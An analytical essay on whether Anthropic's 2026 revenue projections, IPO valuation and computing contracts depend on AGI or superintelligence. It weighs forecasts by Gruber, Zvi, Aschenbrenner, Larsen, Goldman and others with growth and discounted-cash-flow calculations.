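Anthropic would soon lose that premium if its models stopped improving. Epoch AI estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones. Prices also fall quickly once an ability becomes common. According to Morningstar's data, the price of processing a given amount of text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026.

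But Anthropic doesn't have to sell the best model it has. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, so the models it did sell were good enough to attract customers.

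Whether a developer needs faster research to keep its models in the lead depends on what other developers do. If a rival made two years of normal progress in one year while Anthropic made one year of progress, Anthropic would end the year further behind that rival than open models now are behind closed ones. If every developer kept to the old pace, Anthropic could hold its position without speeding up.

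This helps explain why Anthropic wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. It wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using each new leading model to make future models more capable. Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days on its own. It also disclosed in the October filing that it had put off pretraining a new model, the long first stage of training, for more than a month to protect the model from theft. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, so it has more legal freedom than most companies to give up some revenue for safety.

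Anthropic's sales also grew quickly before its research sped up. METR dates the acceleration to October 2025. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, with most of that growth coming before October, and it will grow about 11.5-fold in 2026. Faster research has not increased the percentage growth in revenue, but it may have helped maintain it, since growing twelvefold from $4.59 billion is much harder than from $386 million.

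The claim that faster research requires AI researchers fits Anthropic's past year better than earlier years. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 and attributes most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But people still direct the research, and METR concludes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was fairly confident that its speedup during 2025 came from causes other than AI. So research can speed up without AI researchers, and the AI behind the latest speedup is far from superintelligent.

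Anthropic's revenue therefore depends on superintelligence only indirectly. The company needs better models to meet its projections, and it is trying to build them by automating research that might eventually produce a superintelligence. It can sell the better models whether or not that happens. If Anthropic learned that superintelligence would not arrive before 2031, but that Claude would keep speeding up its research, it would have little reason to lower its 2028 projection of $190 billion to $200 billion.

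Anthropic would have a good reason to lower the projection if its rivals could automate their research and it could not. If no company could, the forecasts for 2030 would probably fall more than the one for 2028, because they depend on two more years of better models.

### Gruber and Zvi on what the share offering assumes

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, thinks Anthropic depends on superintelligence much more directly. In *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, Gruber (2026) argued that the share offering makes sense only if Anthropic is about to win a race to build a "godlike" superintelligence that will take over the world. He wrote it a month before the public filing, in response to Reuters' account of a draft prospectus.

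Gruber had four main reasons. Anthropic was selling computing power for less than it cost, it relied on a few large customers who could leave, free models were catching up, and Anthropic had promised to spend half a trillion dollars on computing.

Later figures weaken the argument about selling at a loss. Gruber wrote that Anthropic would not claim in writing to be profitable, but in the October filing it reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter. It lost money again in the third quarter, with an operating margin of minus 3%, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It therefore spent about $1.03 for each dollar of sales, including the cost of developing new models, compared with more than $2.70 in 2025.

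Anthropic has also become less dependent on its largest customers, and it may be able to sell much more to the others. The analyst Ben Bajarin calculated that its large customers in the Fortune 500 spend an average of less than 0.1% of their expenses on Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s S-1 Draws Reactions*. The ten that spend the most pay more than eight times the average, but still less than 1% of their expenses. If the others spent as much as those ten, Anthropic's revenue from the group would grow about eightfold without any superintelligence. Some never will, because companies such as railroads have less use for coding agents than software companies do.

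Gruber's worries about free models and computing costs are better founded. Anthropic's commitments for purchases and leases had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic will earn enough to justify its share price. But at $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 23 times the operating profit that Goldman expects it to make in 2030, and an investor who trusts that forecast could pay that price without expecting superintelligence. Gruber's description would fit an investor who thinks the forecast is far too high but still buys the shares as a bet on superintelligence.

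Zvi, who calls Anthropic's projections modest, expects AI to improve very quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, Zvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Someone who thinks that likely would not be surprised by $200 billion of revenue in 2028.

Zvi and Gruber therefore disagree mainly about whether Anthropic's plans can succeed. Both think the company is trying to build something far more powerful than office software. Gruber compares the belief that it will succeed to a religious cult's belief in the rapture, while Zvi thinks it may succeed soon and that the result could be disastrous. Without contradicting himself, Zvi could call the projections modest and still expect Anthropic to miss them if AI stopped speeding up its research.

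## The trillion-dollar forecast for 2027, and dating AGI from revenue

Leopold Aschenbrenner runs Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on companies he expects to gain from AI. According to Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3*, Aschenbrenner forecast in a letter to his investors dated November 24, 2026, that the combined run-rate revenue of the leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, would exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Their combined run-rate revenue is now about $131 billion.

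Early in 2026, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that if Anthropic's revenue keeps growing tenfold a year, we can use it to estimate when AGI will arrive. This reverses Aschenbrenner's method of estimating revenue from what he thinks AI will be able to do.

### The growth needed to reach $1 trillion

The two companies' combined revenue would have to grow by about 15.6% a month for 14 months to get from $131 billion in October 2026 to $1 trillion in December 2027. With the mistaken $68 billion estimate for OpenAI, the starting point would be $149 billion, and revenue would still have to grow by 14.6% a month.

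Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew by an average of 7.6% a month from July to October. OpenAI's sales were flat in October, so the two companies' combined revenue grew by about 8% that month, compared with about 17% a month over the first eight months of 2026. Aschenbrenner therefore expects growth to return almost to that earlier pace and stay there for more than a year, starting from a much larger base. We can check this forecast before the end of 2027. On a steady path to $1 trillion, their combined run-rate revenue would be about $418 billion at the end of June that year. If OpenAI only matched FutureSearch's median forecast of $95 billion, Anthropic would need about $323 billion by then, four times what it had in October.

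NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa* describes the forecast as more than $1 trillion of revenue in 2027. That is a much larger claim than a run rate of $1 trillion in December, because companies growing steadily toward that rate would earn about $510 billion over the year. Even $510 billion is more than twice what others expect. Analysts forecast about $130 billion for Anthropic in 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter*, and OpenAI forecasts $105 billion for itself.

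Aschenbrenner also gives two figures for Anthropic alone, depending on how heavily governments or developers restrict AI. The table compares these with the range he says professional investors expect, and with what would happen if Anthropic kept growing at its recent pace.

| Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of 2027 | Multiple of October 2026 | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| $120–200 billion: investors' expectations | 1.5–2.5 | 2.8–6.7% |
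| $226 billion: the July to October pace continues | 2.8 | 7.6% |
| $420 billion: Aschenbrenner, heavy restrictions | 5.2 | 12.5% |
| $1.2 trillion: Aschenbrenner, lighter restrictions | 14.8 | 21.2% |

The investors' range comes from Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), a hostile review of the letter. Aschenbrenner thinks their estimate is the radical one. He has a point, because Anthropic would end up in that range only if it grew even more slowly than it did from July to October, a slow period. But even his lower figure requires much faster growth than in those months. His higher figure is almost exactly what Anthropic would reach by growing tenfold a year from October, the rate Larsen uses. Aschenbrenner also fitted a curve to past revenue, which gave $6 trillion for the two companies, though he calls that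 calculation naive.

### Two ways to earn $1 trillion

Aschenbrenner suggests two ways the developers could earn this much. In one, the world's employers, who pay white-collar workers $30 trillion a year, spend about 3% of that on AI agents. That comes to $900 billion, so reaching $1 trillion would take slightly more than 3%.

If AI costs half as much as a human worker, it would have to do about 7% of the world's office work to bring in $1 trillion, and if it costs a tenth as much, it would have to do 33%. Employers would have to hand over this work within 14 months. Goldman's forecast for Anthropic requires AI to do a similar amount of work, but employers would have three more years to test the systems and reorganize around them.

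The other way is for 50,000 people to each use about $20 million worth of AI per year. Aschenbrenner estimates that a typical Anthropic researcher already uses that much at list prices. He knows dozens of people who use this much AI, or nearly as much, and expects to know many hundreds by the end of 2027.

Freedom Bunker objects that Anthropic doesn't pay itself for its researchers' use of Claude. Their usage is a cost to the company and shows only that such heavy use is possible. We don't know whether an outside employer would pay $20 million for it. Only about 250 customers now pay Anthropic $10 million or more a year, and most of them are whole organizations.

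Aschenbrenner's own fund is a better example, because it does pay for AI. Its 28 employees together spend about $20 million a year on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*. That is about $700,000 each, which is enormous by most companies' standards, but each employee would have to spend 28 times as much to match Aschenbrenner's heavy user. Hindustan Times calculates that if everyone at the three largest hedge funds of a certain type spent three times as much per person as Aschenbrenner's staff, AI developers would earn about $25 billion. They might earn another $25 billion if everyone at the trading firm Jane Street spent ten times as much as Aschenbrenner's staff. Together, these firms would supply only 5% of the trillion, though they are among the richest employers in the world for their size.

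Drug companies and other research firms could also become heavy users. A firm would pay $20 million a year for one person's AI only if that person could use it to do the work of about 100 programmers, or something equally valuable. That would require agents that can work for long periods with little checking. Anthropic's researchers seem to get enough value from such agents to justify the computing cost, but they are unusually good at using Claude, and better AI is worth more to Anthropic than to almost anyone else.

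### What Aschenbrenner expects AI to do by then

Aschenbrenner expects "full-on superintelligence in 2028", according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. He forecasts that the developers will reach $1 trillion in revenue before then, by the end of 2027, so learning that superintelligence would not arrive before 2028 would give him no reason to lower the figure.

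Aschenbrenner would have a strong reason to lower his forecast if AI stopped speeding up AI research. He believes AI is already improving 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it used to because developers' models do much of the research, which is close to METR's estimate of 1.9 times for Anthropic. He expects 2027 to bring three years' worth of progress at the old pace, with a range of two to six. He also expects Claude to have fully automated half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, and AI systems to be better AI researchers than any human by the end of the year.

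The evidence for these dates is weaker than METR's evidence for the speedup so far. Aschenbrenner fitted S-shaped curves to ratings of how much of each research task Claude can do, then extended them several months at a time. Nobody has ever given a task the highest automation rating, so he had no data to fit for that level. He acknowledges in a note that this curve is an assumption.

The most dramatic steps would also come too late to add much revenue in 2027. If Claude reached 95% automation in November, Anthropic would have about a month to use it to develop a better model, test that model and sell it to enough customers to change December's sales. Most of the $1 trillion would have to come from models that went on sale by about the middle of the year. Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore depends more on fast progress in the first half of 2027 than on Claude becoming a superhuman researcher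 in December.

Those models would have to be very good. According to *65 Prozent Verlust*, Aschenbrenner expects AI to go from handling single tasks to being able to do the work of whole departments. The article says he compares the year's progress to going from the level of a high-school student to that of a software developer or a law student on a summer placement. An AI that good at every kind of office work would be close to AGI as defined here, but far from superintelligence.

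His figure for heavy restrictions is 65% below his figure for lighter ones, which suggests how much of the forecast depends on fast progress. This is only a rough guide, since restrictions could also keep finished models from customers. He does not seem to think moderate regulation would hurt the developers much. He says that if it cut 2027's progress from three years' worth to two, AI would still improve several times as fast as investors expect, which he estimates from share prices at 0.3 to 0.6 years' worth. If he is right about that, most investors are forecasting revenue on the assumption that progress is about to slow, so their forecasts do not depend on superintelligence.

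### Aschenbrenner's stake in Anthropic

About half of the roughly $10 billion that Situational Awareness still manages is in Anthropic, so the fund would double if that stake tripled in value. The fund first invested in early 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, and at the November offering price its stake had risen 14.8-fold. Aschenbrenner is married to the chief of staff to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He told investors that he and his spouse never discuss confidential company information and that the fund's trades in Anthropic shares now need advance approval.

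These interests give him a reason to talk up Anthropic, but we would also expect someone who sincerely believed the forecast to have them. He has said the fund may shift some money out of Anthropic, though he remains "highly bullish" on it at the offering price, according to Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*.

His record is mixed. In June 2024 he published an essay that predicted much of the current spending on AI data centers, and he grew a fund from about $100 million to $40 billion. The fund then lost 67% in July 2026, mostly because he had borrowed heavily to buy AI shares that fell. That was a failure to manage risk, and it is little evidence of how fast AI will improve. More relevant is that he also lost money betting against software and outsourcing companies that he expected AI to ruin. Some of their shares rose by 30 to 50%, so investors,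 at least, did not expect AI to replace those companies as soon as he did.

He attributes the slowdown in Anthropic's growth, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, to an unusually bad quarter in a naturally uneven series. Growth of 14% in October gives this some support, but his forecast requires the two companies to average about 55% growth a quarter through the end of 2027, so bad quarters would have to be rare.

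### Larsen's argument

Larsen's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, reaching about $10 billion a year at the end of 2025, and may keep growing at this rate.
2. The leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI is achieved.
3. AGI will therefore arrive between the end of 2026, when Anthropic reaches $100 billion, and the end of 2028, when it reaches $10 trillion.

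Larsen defines AGI as AI that contributes more to AI research than people do, so that research would slow more if the AI disappeared than if the people did, but thinks the argument works for any reasonable definition.

The lower limit of $100 billion reflects Larsen's view that AGI was unlikely during 2026. The upper limit of $10 trillion is based on the size of the world economy. A company earning that much would take in nearly a tenth of current world output, and Larsen guesses that the whole AI industry would then be worth half or more of that output. AI probably could not earn that much without being able to do most kinds of work.

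Larsen prefers revenue to other ways of predicting AGI because it measures what AI does for customers. A forecaster who uses test scores or computing power has to guess which score, or how much computing, corresponds to AGI. Larsen also has to guess a level of revenue, but the guess can be very imprecise. The upper limit in the second premise is 100 times the lower one, and revenue growing tenfold a year would go from one to the other in only two years.

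### Testing the growth premise

Larsen's first premise is close to coming true. Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew from about $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $81 billion by the end of October. It would have to grow by about 11% a month in November and December to reach $100 billion on schedule.

But most of that growth came early in the year. Tenfold growth in a year requires 21% a month, and Anthropic averaged 7.6% from July to October, which would multiply revenue by only 2.4 over a year. The dates in Larsen's conclusion change a great deal if growth stays below 21%:

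| Growth per month from October 2026 | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21%, or tenfold a year | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 14%, as in October | December 2026 | June 2028 | November 2029 |
| 7.6%, as from July to October | January 2027 | September 2029 | April 2032 |

At the slowest growth rate, Larsen's two-year window grows to more than five years. The second premise covers a wide range, so it gives a precise date only while growth is extremely fast.

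The premises also don't match, because the first describes Anthropic and the second describes the leading company. At the end of 2025 the leader was OpenAI, with run-rate revenue of more than $20 billion. The leader's revenue has therefore grown about fourfold in 2026, to Anthropic's $81 billion. Some of Anthropic's earlier growth came from catching up with larger companies, which it can no longer do now that it leads.

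Larsen considers the first premise dubious and expects growth to slow, but doesn't know when. A commenter replied that computing power was one reason to expect a slowdown. The commenter thought Anthropic's computing supply would only roughly triple in 2027, so the company would have to earn about three times as much per unit of computing to increase revenue tenfold. To reach Aschenbrenner's $1.2 trillion, it would have to earn about five times as much per unit. New Street Research expects revenue per gigawatt to rise only 1.6-fold over four years. In the past, Anthropic could grow by moving computers from research to serving customers, but it can move only so many before its research suffers.

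### How growth slows as companies get larger

Growth usually slows well before a company runs short of customers. Data from the investment firm ICONIQ show that once a fast-growing software company passes $50 million in revenue, its growth rate tends to fall by a third to a half each time its revenue doubles. A company growing by 100% at $100 million would be growing by 50 to 67% at $200 million and by 25 to 44% at $400 million.

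Anthropic has not followed ICONIQ's pattern. Its revenue grew by about 840% in 2024, a little over three doublings, so under that pattern it should have grown by 90% to 230% in 2025. It grew by nearly 1,100%, and it will grow by about as much in 2026.

Other large companies have grown very quickly, but usually for a reason that soon passed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the video-call company Zoom doubled its sales in a quarter when it was already taking in more than $1 billion a year, and the vaccine maker Moderna multiplied its sales by 2.5 in a quarter from a run rate of $7 billion. Growth at both companies collapsed once the surge in demand ended. Nvidia kept roughly doubling its revenue each year after passing $100 billion, but it did so by selling chips for the same AI boom. Anthropic's defenders reply that no emergency forced anyone to buy Claude, and that sales grew because the product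 got better. That is a good reason to expect its growth to last longer than Moderna's, but it doesn't show that growth can continue at the same rate.

If ICONIQ's pattern began to apply to Anthropic now, the bank forecasts would still be plausible. If growth started at Anthropic's July to October pace, about 140% a year, it would fall to between 26% and 52% a year by the time run-rate revenue reached $442 billion, Goldman's revenue figure for 2029. Goldman expects 55% growth in 2030, just above that range. If growth started at October's faster pace, it would still be between 70% and 140% a year at that size. So we can't use the pattern to judge whether Goldman is too optimistic until we know which pace is typical.

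Aschenbrenner's forecast is much harder to reconcile with ICONIQ's pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to grow about 470% a year, without slowing, through nearly three doublings of revenue. Under ICONIQ's pattern, their growth rate would fall by 70 to 87% over those doublings.

### Does enough revenue show that AGI has arrived?

Some critics call Larsen's argument circular. If a company can earn $10 trillion only by building AGI, someone who doubts that AGI is near will also doubt that the revenue is coming. They would expect growth to stop at whatever level ordinary AI can support. Extending the revenue curve past that level assumes what Larsen wants to show.

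Supporters reply that the revenue growth so far is itself evidence that AI is getting closer to AGI. Customers pay more as models become able to do more of their work, and a model that could do all of it would be AGI. This seems right about the revenue Anthropic has already earned, but it doesn't support the projected part of the curve. A forecaster needs some other reason to believe that models will keep improving, such as measurements of their abilities or of the pace of research.

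Critics also object that a company can earn a lot from wide use of AI that falls short of AGI. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota about $330 billion, both without AGI. Supporters answer that Walmart mostly sells goods that people would have bought elsewhere, while AI companies have to create something new to sell. But AI companies also compete for money that employers already spend on software, legal advice and engineers, which makes the distinction less clear.

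This objection has led some supporters to narrow the argument. They accept that AI only slightly better than today's might earn $10 trillion a year after another decade of adoption, but they think it could not do so by 2029, because there would be too little time to build products around it and change whole industries. A system that could simply take over a professional's job would spread much faster. The revenue that would indicate AGI is therefore lower for earlier years, and $1 trillion in 2027 would be much stronger evidence of it than $1 trillion in 2035.

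A developer might also build AGI and not sell it. It could keep the system for its own research, judge it too dangerous to release, or be forbidden to release it. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public for about four months in 2026. AGI in Larsen's sense is AI that does most of the work of AI research. Developers would have good reason to use such a system themselves first, so it might not soon earn them the trillions of dollars that Larsen's supporters expect. It might even reduce their sales for a while by using computers that now serve customers. AGI could then arrive while revenue still looks ordinary, and forecasters watching only revenue would notice it late.

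Evidence from 2026 is consistent with Larsen's lower limit. Anthropic's revenue is close to $100 billion, and the company does not seem to have AGI by Larsen's definition. If METR's estimate is right, removing AI would slow Anthropic's progress by about half. Removing the people would probably slow it more, because METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions on its own.

### Which revenue forecasts would assume AGI

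If revenue can't exceed some level without AGI, any forecast above that level depends on AGI. Larsen's upper limit for that level is $10 trillion, and even Goldman's forecast for Anthropic in 2030 is only 7% of that.

We can still use the range below $10 trillion to estimate how likely AGI would be by the time a company reached each forecast. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive between $100 billion and $10 trillion in revenue, and is equally likely to arrive during each doubling in that range. Larsen doesn't make the second assumption, but it is a simple way to spread the probability.

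| Anthropic's revenue | Chance that AGI has arrived by then |
|---|---|
| $195 billion: its own projection for 2028 | 15% |
| $505 billion: New Street for 2030 | 35% |
| $685 billion: Goldman for 2030 | 42% |
| $1.2 trillion: Aschenbrenner's higher run rate for the end of 2027 | 54% |

A forecast depends on AGI only to the extent that revenue would be lower without it, and these percentages don't measure that. A developer could build AGI in its laboratory in 2029 and add little to its 2030 sales, while customers kept buying the coding agents they already used. Someone who accepts Larsen's range could therefore believe Goldman's forecast, think there is a 42% chance of AGI by then, and still expect nearly all of the $685 billion to come from weaker systems.

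It is harder to believe that today's models could bring Anthropic $1.2 trillion in revenue by the end of 2027. Anthropic would have only 14 months to find the customers, so it couldn't rely on companies slowly learning to use those models. It would need to sell AI that could take over large parts of people's jobs almost as soon as companies bought it.

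## What share prices and computing contracts require

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, 2026). It projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. Even if all of that revenue were profit, Anthropic would need almost eight such years to earn $1.5 trillion.

A revenue forecast for 2028 covers one year and ignores costs. A share price depends on how much money investors expect the company to have left after costs in every future year. Someone can believe the 2028 forecast and still think the shares are far too expensive. And if the shares are worth their price only because superintelligence might arrive in 2035, we can't infer from that whether revenue in 2028 depends on it.

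Computing contracts are a better check on near-term revenue, because much of the money falls due before 2031.

### Discounted cash flow

Investors often value a company by estimating its free cash flow, which is the revenue left after operating costs, taxes and investment. They then reduce each future year's amount, because they could earn a return elsewhere while they wait and because the money may never come. This method is called discounted cash flow, and the yearly reduction is the discount rate. At a rate of 10%, $100 that arrives in ten years is worth $39 today, compared with $25 at 15%.

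Analysts usually forecast a company's cash flow for about ten years and assume slow, steady growth after that. Suppose a company will have free cash flow of $102 next year, growing by 2% a year. At a discount rate of 15%, all its future cash flow is worth $102 divided by 13% (the discount rate minus the growth rate), or about $785 today.

Analysts can also run the calculation backward. They start from the price investors paid and work out how much revenue would justify it.

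### How much revenue the 2026 valuations require

Peterson (2026) did this in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* for the prices at which OpenAI and Anthropic raised money in spring 2026. OpenAI was then valued at $852 billion and had run-rate revenue of $24 billion, while Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and had run-rate revenue of $47 billion.

Everything else in the calculation is an assumption. In the reference case, revenue grows at a constant rate for ten years, and the discount rate is 15%. Free cash flow starts at minus 10% of revenue and rises in a straight line to 25%. After year ten, it grows by 2% a year forever. Peterson then solves for the revenue in year ten that makes the two sides of this equation equal:

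Price = the sum, over years 1 to 10, of revenue × margin ÷ 1.15^year, plus year-10 cash flow × 1.02 ÷ 0.13 ÷ 1.15^10

For Anthropic, the answer is $1.469 trillion, which requires growth of 41% a year. We can check it by working through the years:

| Year | Revenue | Margin | Free cash flow | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $66 billion | −6.5% | −$4 billion | −$4 billion |
| 4 | $186 billion | 4% | $7 billion | $4 billion |
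| 7 | $523 billion | 14.5% | $76 billion | $29 billion |
| 10 | $1,469 billion | 25% | $367 billion | $91 billion |
| Years 1 to 10 together | | | | $253 billion |
| All later years | | | | $712 billion |

The last two rows add up to $965 billion, the price investors paid. Almost three-quarters of that value comes from the years after 2036. The first four years, to spring 2030, are together worth about minus $1 billion. In this calculation, revenue in 2028 matters to shareholders only as a step toward much larger revenue later.

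OpenAI would need $1.321 trillion in year ten, so the two companies together would need $2.79 trillion. The total changes enormously with the assumptions:

| Change from the reference case | Combined revenue needed in year ten |
|---|---|
| None | $2.79 trillion |
| Discount rate of 10% | $1.21 trillion |
| Final margin of 40% | $1.68 trillion |
| Discount rate of 10% and final margin of 40% | $0.73 trillion |
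| No positive cash flow until year seven | $3.07 trillion |
| Cash flow after year ten counts for half as much | $4.56 trillion |
| OpenAI worth $1.43 trillion and Anthropic $2 trillion | $5.37 trillion |
| Those higher prices, with a 10% rate and 40% margin | $1.41 trillion |

A final margin of 40% is generous. By Peterson's rough measure, the established software company ServiceNow keeps about 35% of its revenue as free cash flow, and the consulting firm Accenture about 16%. The 15% discount rate is high for companies this large, though less so for companies whose products change every few months. A 10% rate with a 25% margin seems most reasonable and gives $1.21 trillion.

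Whether these valuations require AGI depends on the same assumptions. The world's employers pay office workers roughly $28 trillion a year. If AI costs half as much as a person for the same work, OpenAI and Anthropic could earn $2.79 trillion by doing 20% of today's office work. If it costs a tenth as much, they would have to do as much work as all office workers do today, which would take something like AGI. To earn $0.73 trillion, they would have to do only 5% to 26% of today's office work, depending on the cost of AI. The companies have until 2036 to reach either figure, so even a valuation that requires AGI doesn't require it by 2030.

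Ordinary subscriptions would supply little of the money. Peterson supposes that by year ten OpenAI has 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business users, about four and eleven times the numbers it reported in February 2026. These would bring in $52.8 billion a year, leaving almost $1.27 trillion to come from usage fees in the reference case. Peterson suggests that investors may be counting on other income, such as royalties on medicines or stakes in companies that use AI, but finds no way to determine what they believed.

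### The November listing price

Anthropic's valuation and sales have both risen since May. If we put a valuation of $1.5 trillion and October's run-rate revenue of $81 billion into Peterson's equation, Anthropic needs about $2.3 trillion in revenue in year ten in the reference case. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% final margin, it needs about $600 billion.

Anthropic would have revenue of about $310 billion in 2030 on the first path and about $180 billion on the second. New Street forecasts $505 billion for that year, and Goldman Sachs forecasts $685 billion. So an investor could pay $83 a share without believing either forecast, but would have to believe that Anthropic will keep growing quickly for years after 2030 and become much more profitable.

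The $1.5 trillion includes shares that employees are due to receive. Without them, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The larger figure is better here because those employees will share in future profits. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They soon fell to about $73 and then rose to $125 in early December, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21*. Expectations about the 2030s are unlikely to have changed by 70% in a few weeks, so the price on any one day is weak evidence of those expectations.

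PitchBook estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its earlier $965 billion valuation. Using a 12% discount rate and assuming that free cash flow would grow by 3% a year in the long run, it found that Anthropic would need free cash flow of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030. PitchBook expects a mature Anthropic to keep 30 to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow, which gives the revenue range.

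For the same price, Peterson's reference case requires only $186 billion in year four, mainly because it assumes growth slows later. PitchBook treats Anthropic as nearly mature by 2030, so most of the growth has to come before then, while Peterson assumes the company grows by 41% a year until 2036.

Goldman's revenue forecast of $685 billion is far above PitchBook's range. But Goldman expects an operating profit of only $65 billion in 2030, about half the free cash flow that PitchBook says the $965 billion price requires. Anthropic could therefore exceed PitchBook's revenue range and still not be worth what investors paid in May, unless its profits kept growing quickly after 2030.

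New Constructs, a research firm, is much more pessimistic. It called the offering "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility" and put Anthropic's value as low as $144 billion, as Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, reports. All of its cases assume that revenue grows elevenfold in 2026 and probably that it doubles in 2027, to about $100 billion:

| Value today | Growth per year, 2028 to 2035 | Approximate revenue in 2035 |
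|---|---|---|
| $144 billion | 20% | $0.4 trillion |
| $1.1 trillion | 36% | $1.2 trillion |
| $2 trillion | 56% | $3.6 trillion |

The lowest value is hard to accept even under its own assumptions. In that case, Anthropic makes an after-tax operating profit of $89 billion in 2035. At a 10% discount rate, five years of such profits would be worth about $157 billion today, excluding anything Anthropic earned later. New Constructs must be assuming very heavy investment along the way or a much higher discount rate.

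Its cases are still useful because they separate the valuation from the near-term forecast. Anthropic's revenue in 2028 would be about $120 billion in the lowest case and $160 billion in the highest, a difference of a third, while its value today differs 14-fold between those cases. Even the $2 trillion case doesn't require Anthropic to meet its own projection for 2028.

### What happens if growth comes a year late

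Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power if AGI was so close. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and at that pace it could pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But Amodei answered that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing for that year and revenue came to only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" (Fortune, 2026). The same would happen if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, or reached $1 trillion a year late.

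Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so it has to guess how much customers will want. If a company plans for revenue to grow tenfold in a year and that growth comes a year late, it has ordered ten times the capacity it can afford. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, therefore chose to buy less and risk turning some customers away. Anthropic is trying to build extremely powerful AI, but he did not want the company's survival to depend on when that AI arrives.

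Anthropic has signed very large contracts since then. By November 10, it had committed to pay $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due within 12 months of September 30, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. About $452 billion is due by the end of 2030, according to finanzen.net's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026), and the rest is due by 2045. The National Law Review reports that Anthropic expects it could pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without a fixed price.

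Anthropic can't easily get out of most of its computing contracts. An earlier draft of its prospectus listed $518 billion of them, about 80% of which was impossible to cancel or payable whether or not Anthropic used the computers, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. It must spend at least $111.1 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, and pay the difference if it uses less. Its agreements with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, are more flexible, since either side can end most of them with 90 days' notice.

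From late 2027 through 2030, Anthropic has to pay about $381 billion for computing, or $117 billion a year. It spent almost 60% of its revenue on computing in the third quarter of 2026. To keep that share at 60%, it would need revenue averaging about $195 billion a year over that period. Understanding AI similarly concludes that annual revenue has to reach the hundreds of billions.

That average matches Anthropic's projection for 2028 and is well below what Goldman and New Street forecast for 2030. Anthropic could probably meet it by selling better versions of its current products. But the company will almost certainly sign more contracts, so $195 billion is a minimum for the growth it is planning.

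Anthropic could also survive a delay. If Goldman's forecast came true a year late, Anthropic would earn about $880 billion from 2027 through 2030 and spend only about half of that on its existing contracts.

A complete halt in growth would be more dangerous. If revenue stayed at October's pace, Anthropic would take in about $344 billion by the end of 2030. It also had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, and raised about $105 billion by selling shares. After paying its $452 billion, it would have about $129 billion left for salaries, partners' fees and everything else. Those costs were roughly $7 billion in the third quarter, and at that rate they would use up nearly all of the remainder. Anthropic would therefore be close to running out of money by the end of 2030, with about $450 billion still to pay.

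Slow growth would also make borrowing more expensive. Anthropic can pay some of its equipment leases by issuing the chip designer Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add $1.7 billion a year in interest.

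### OpenAI's narrower margin for error

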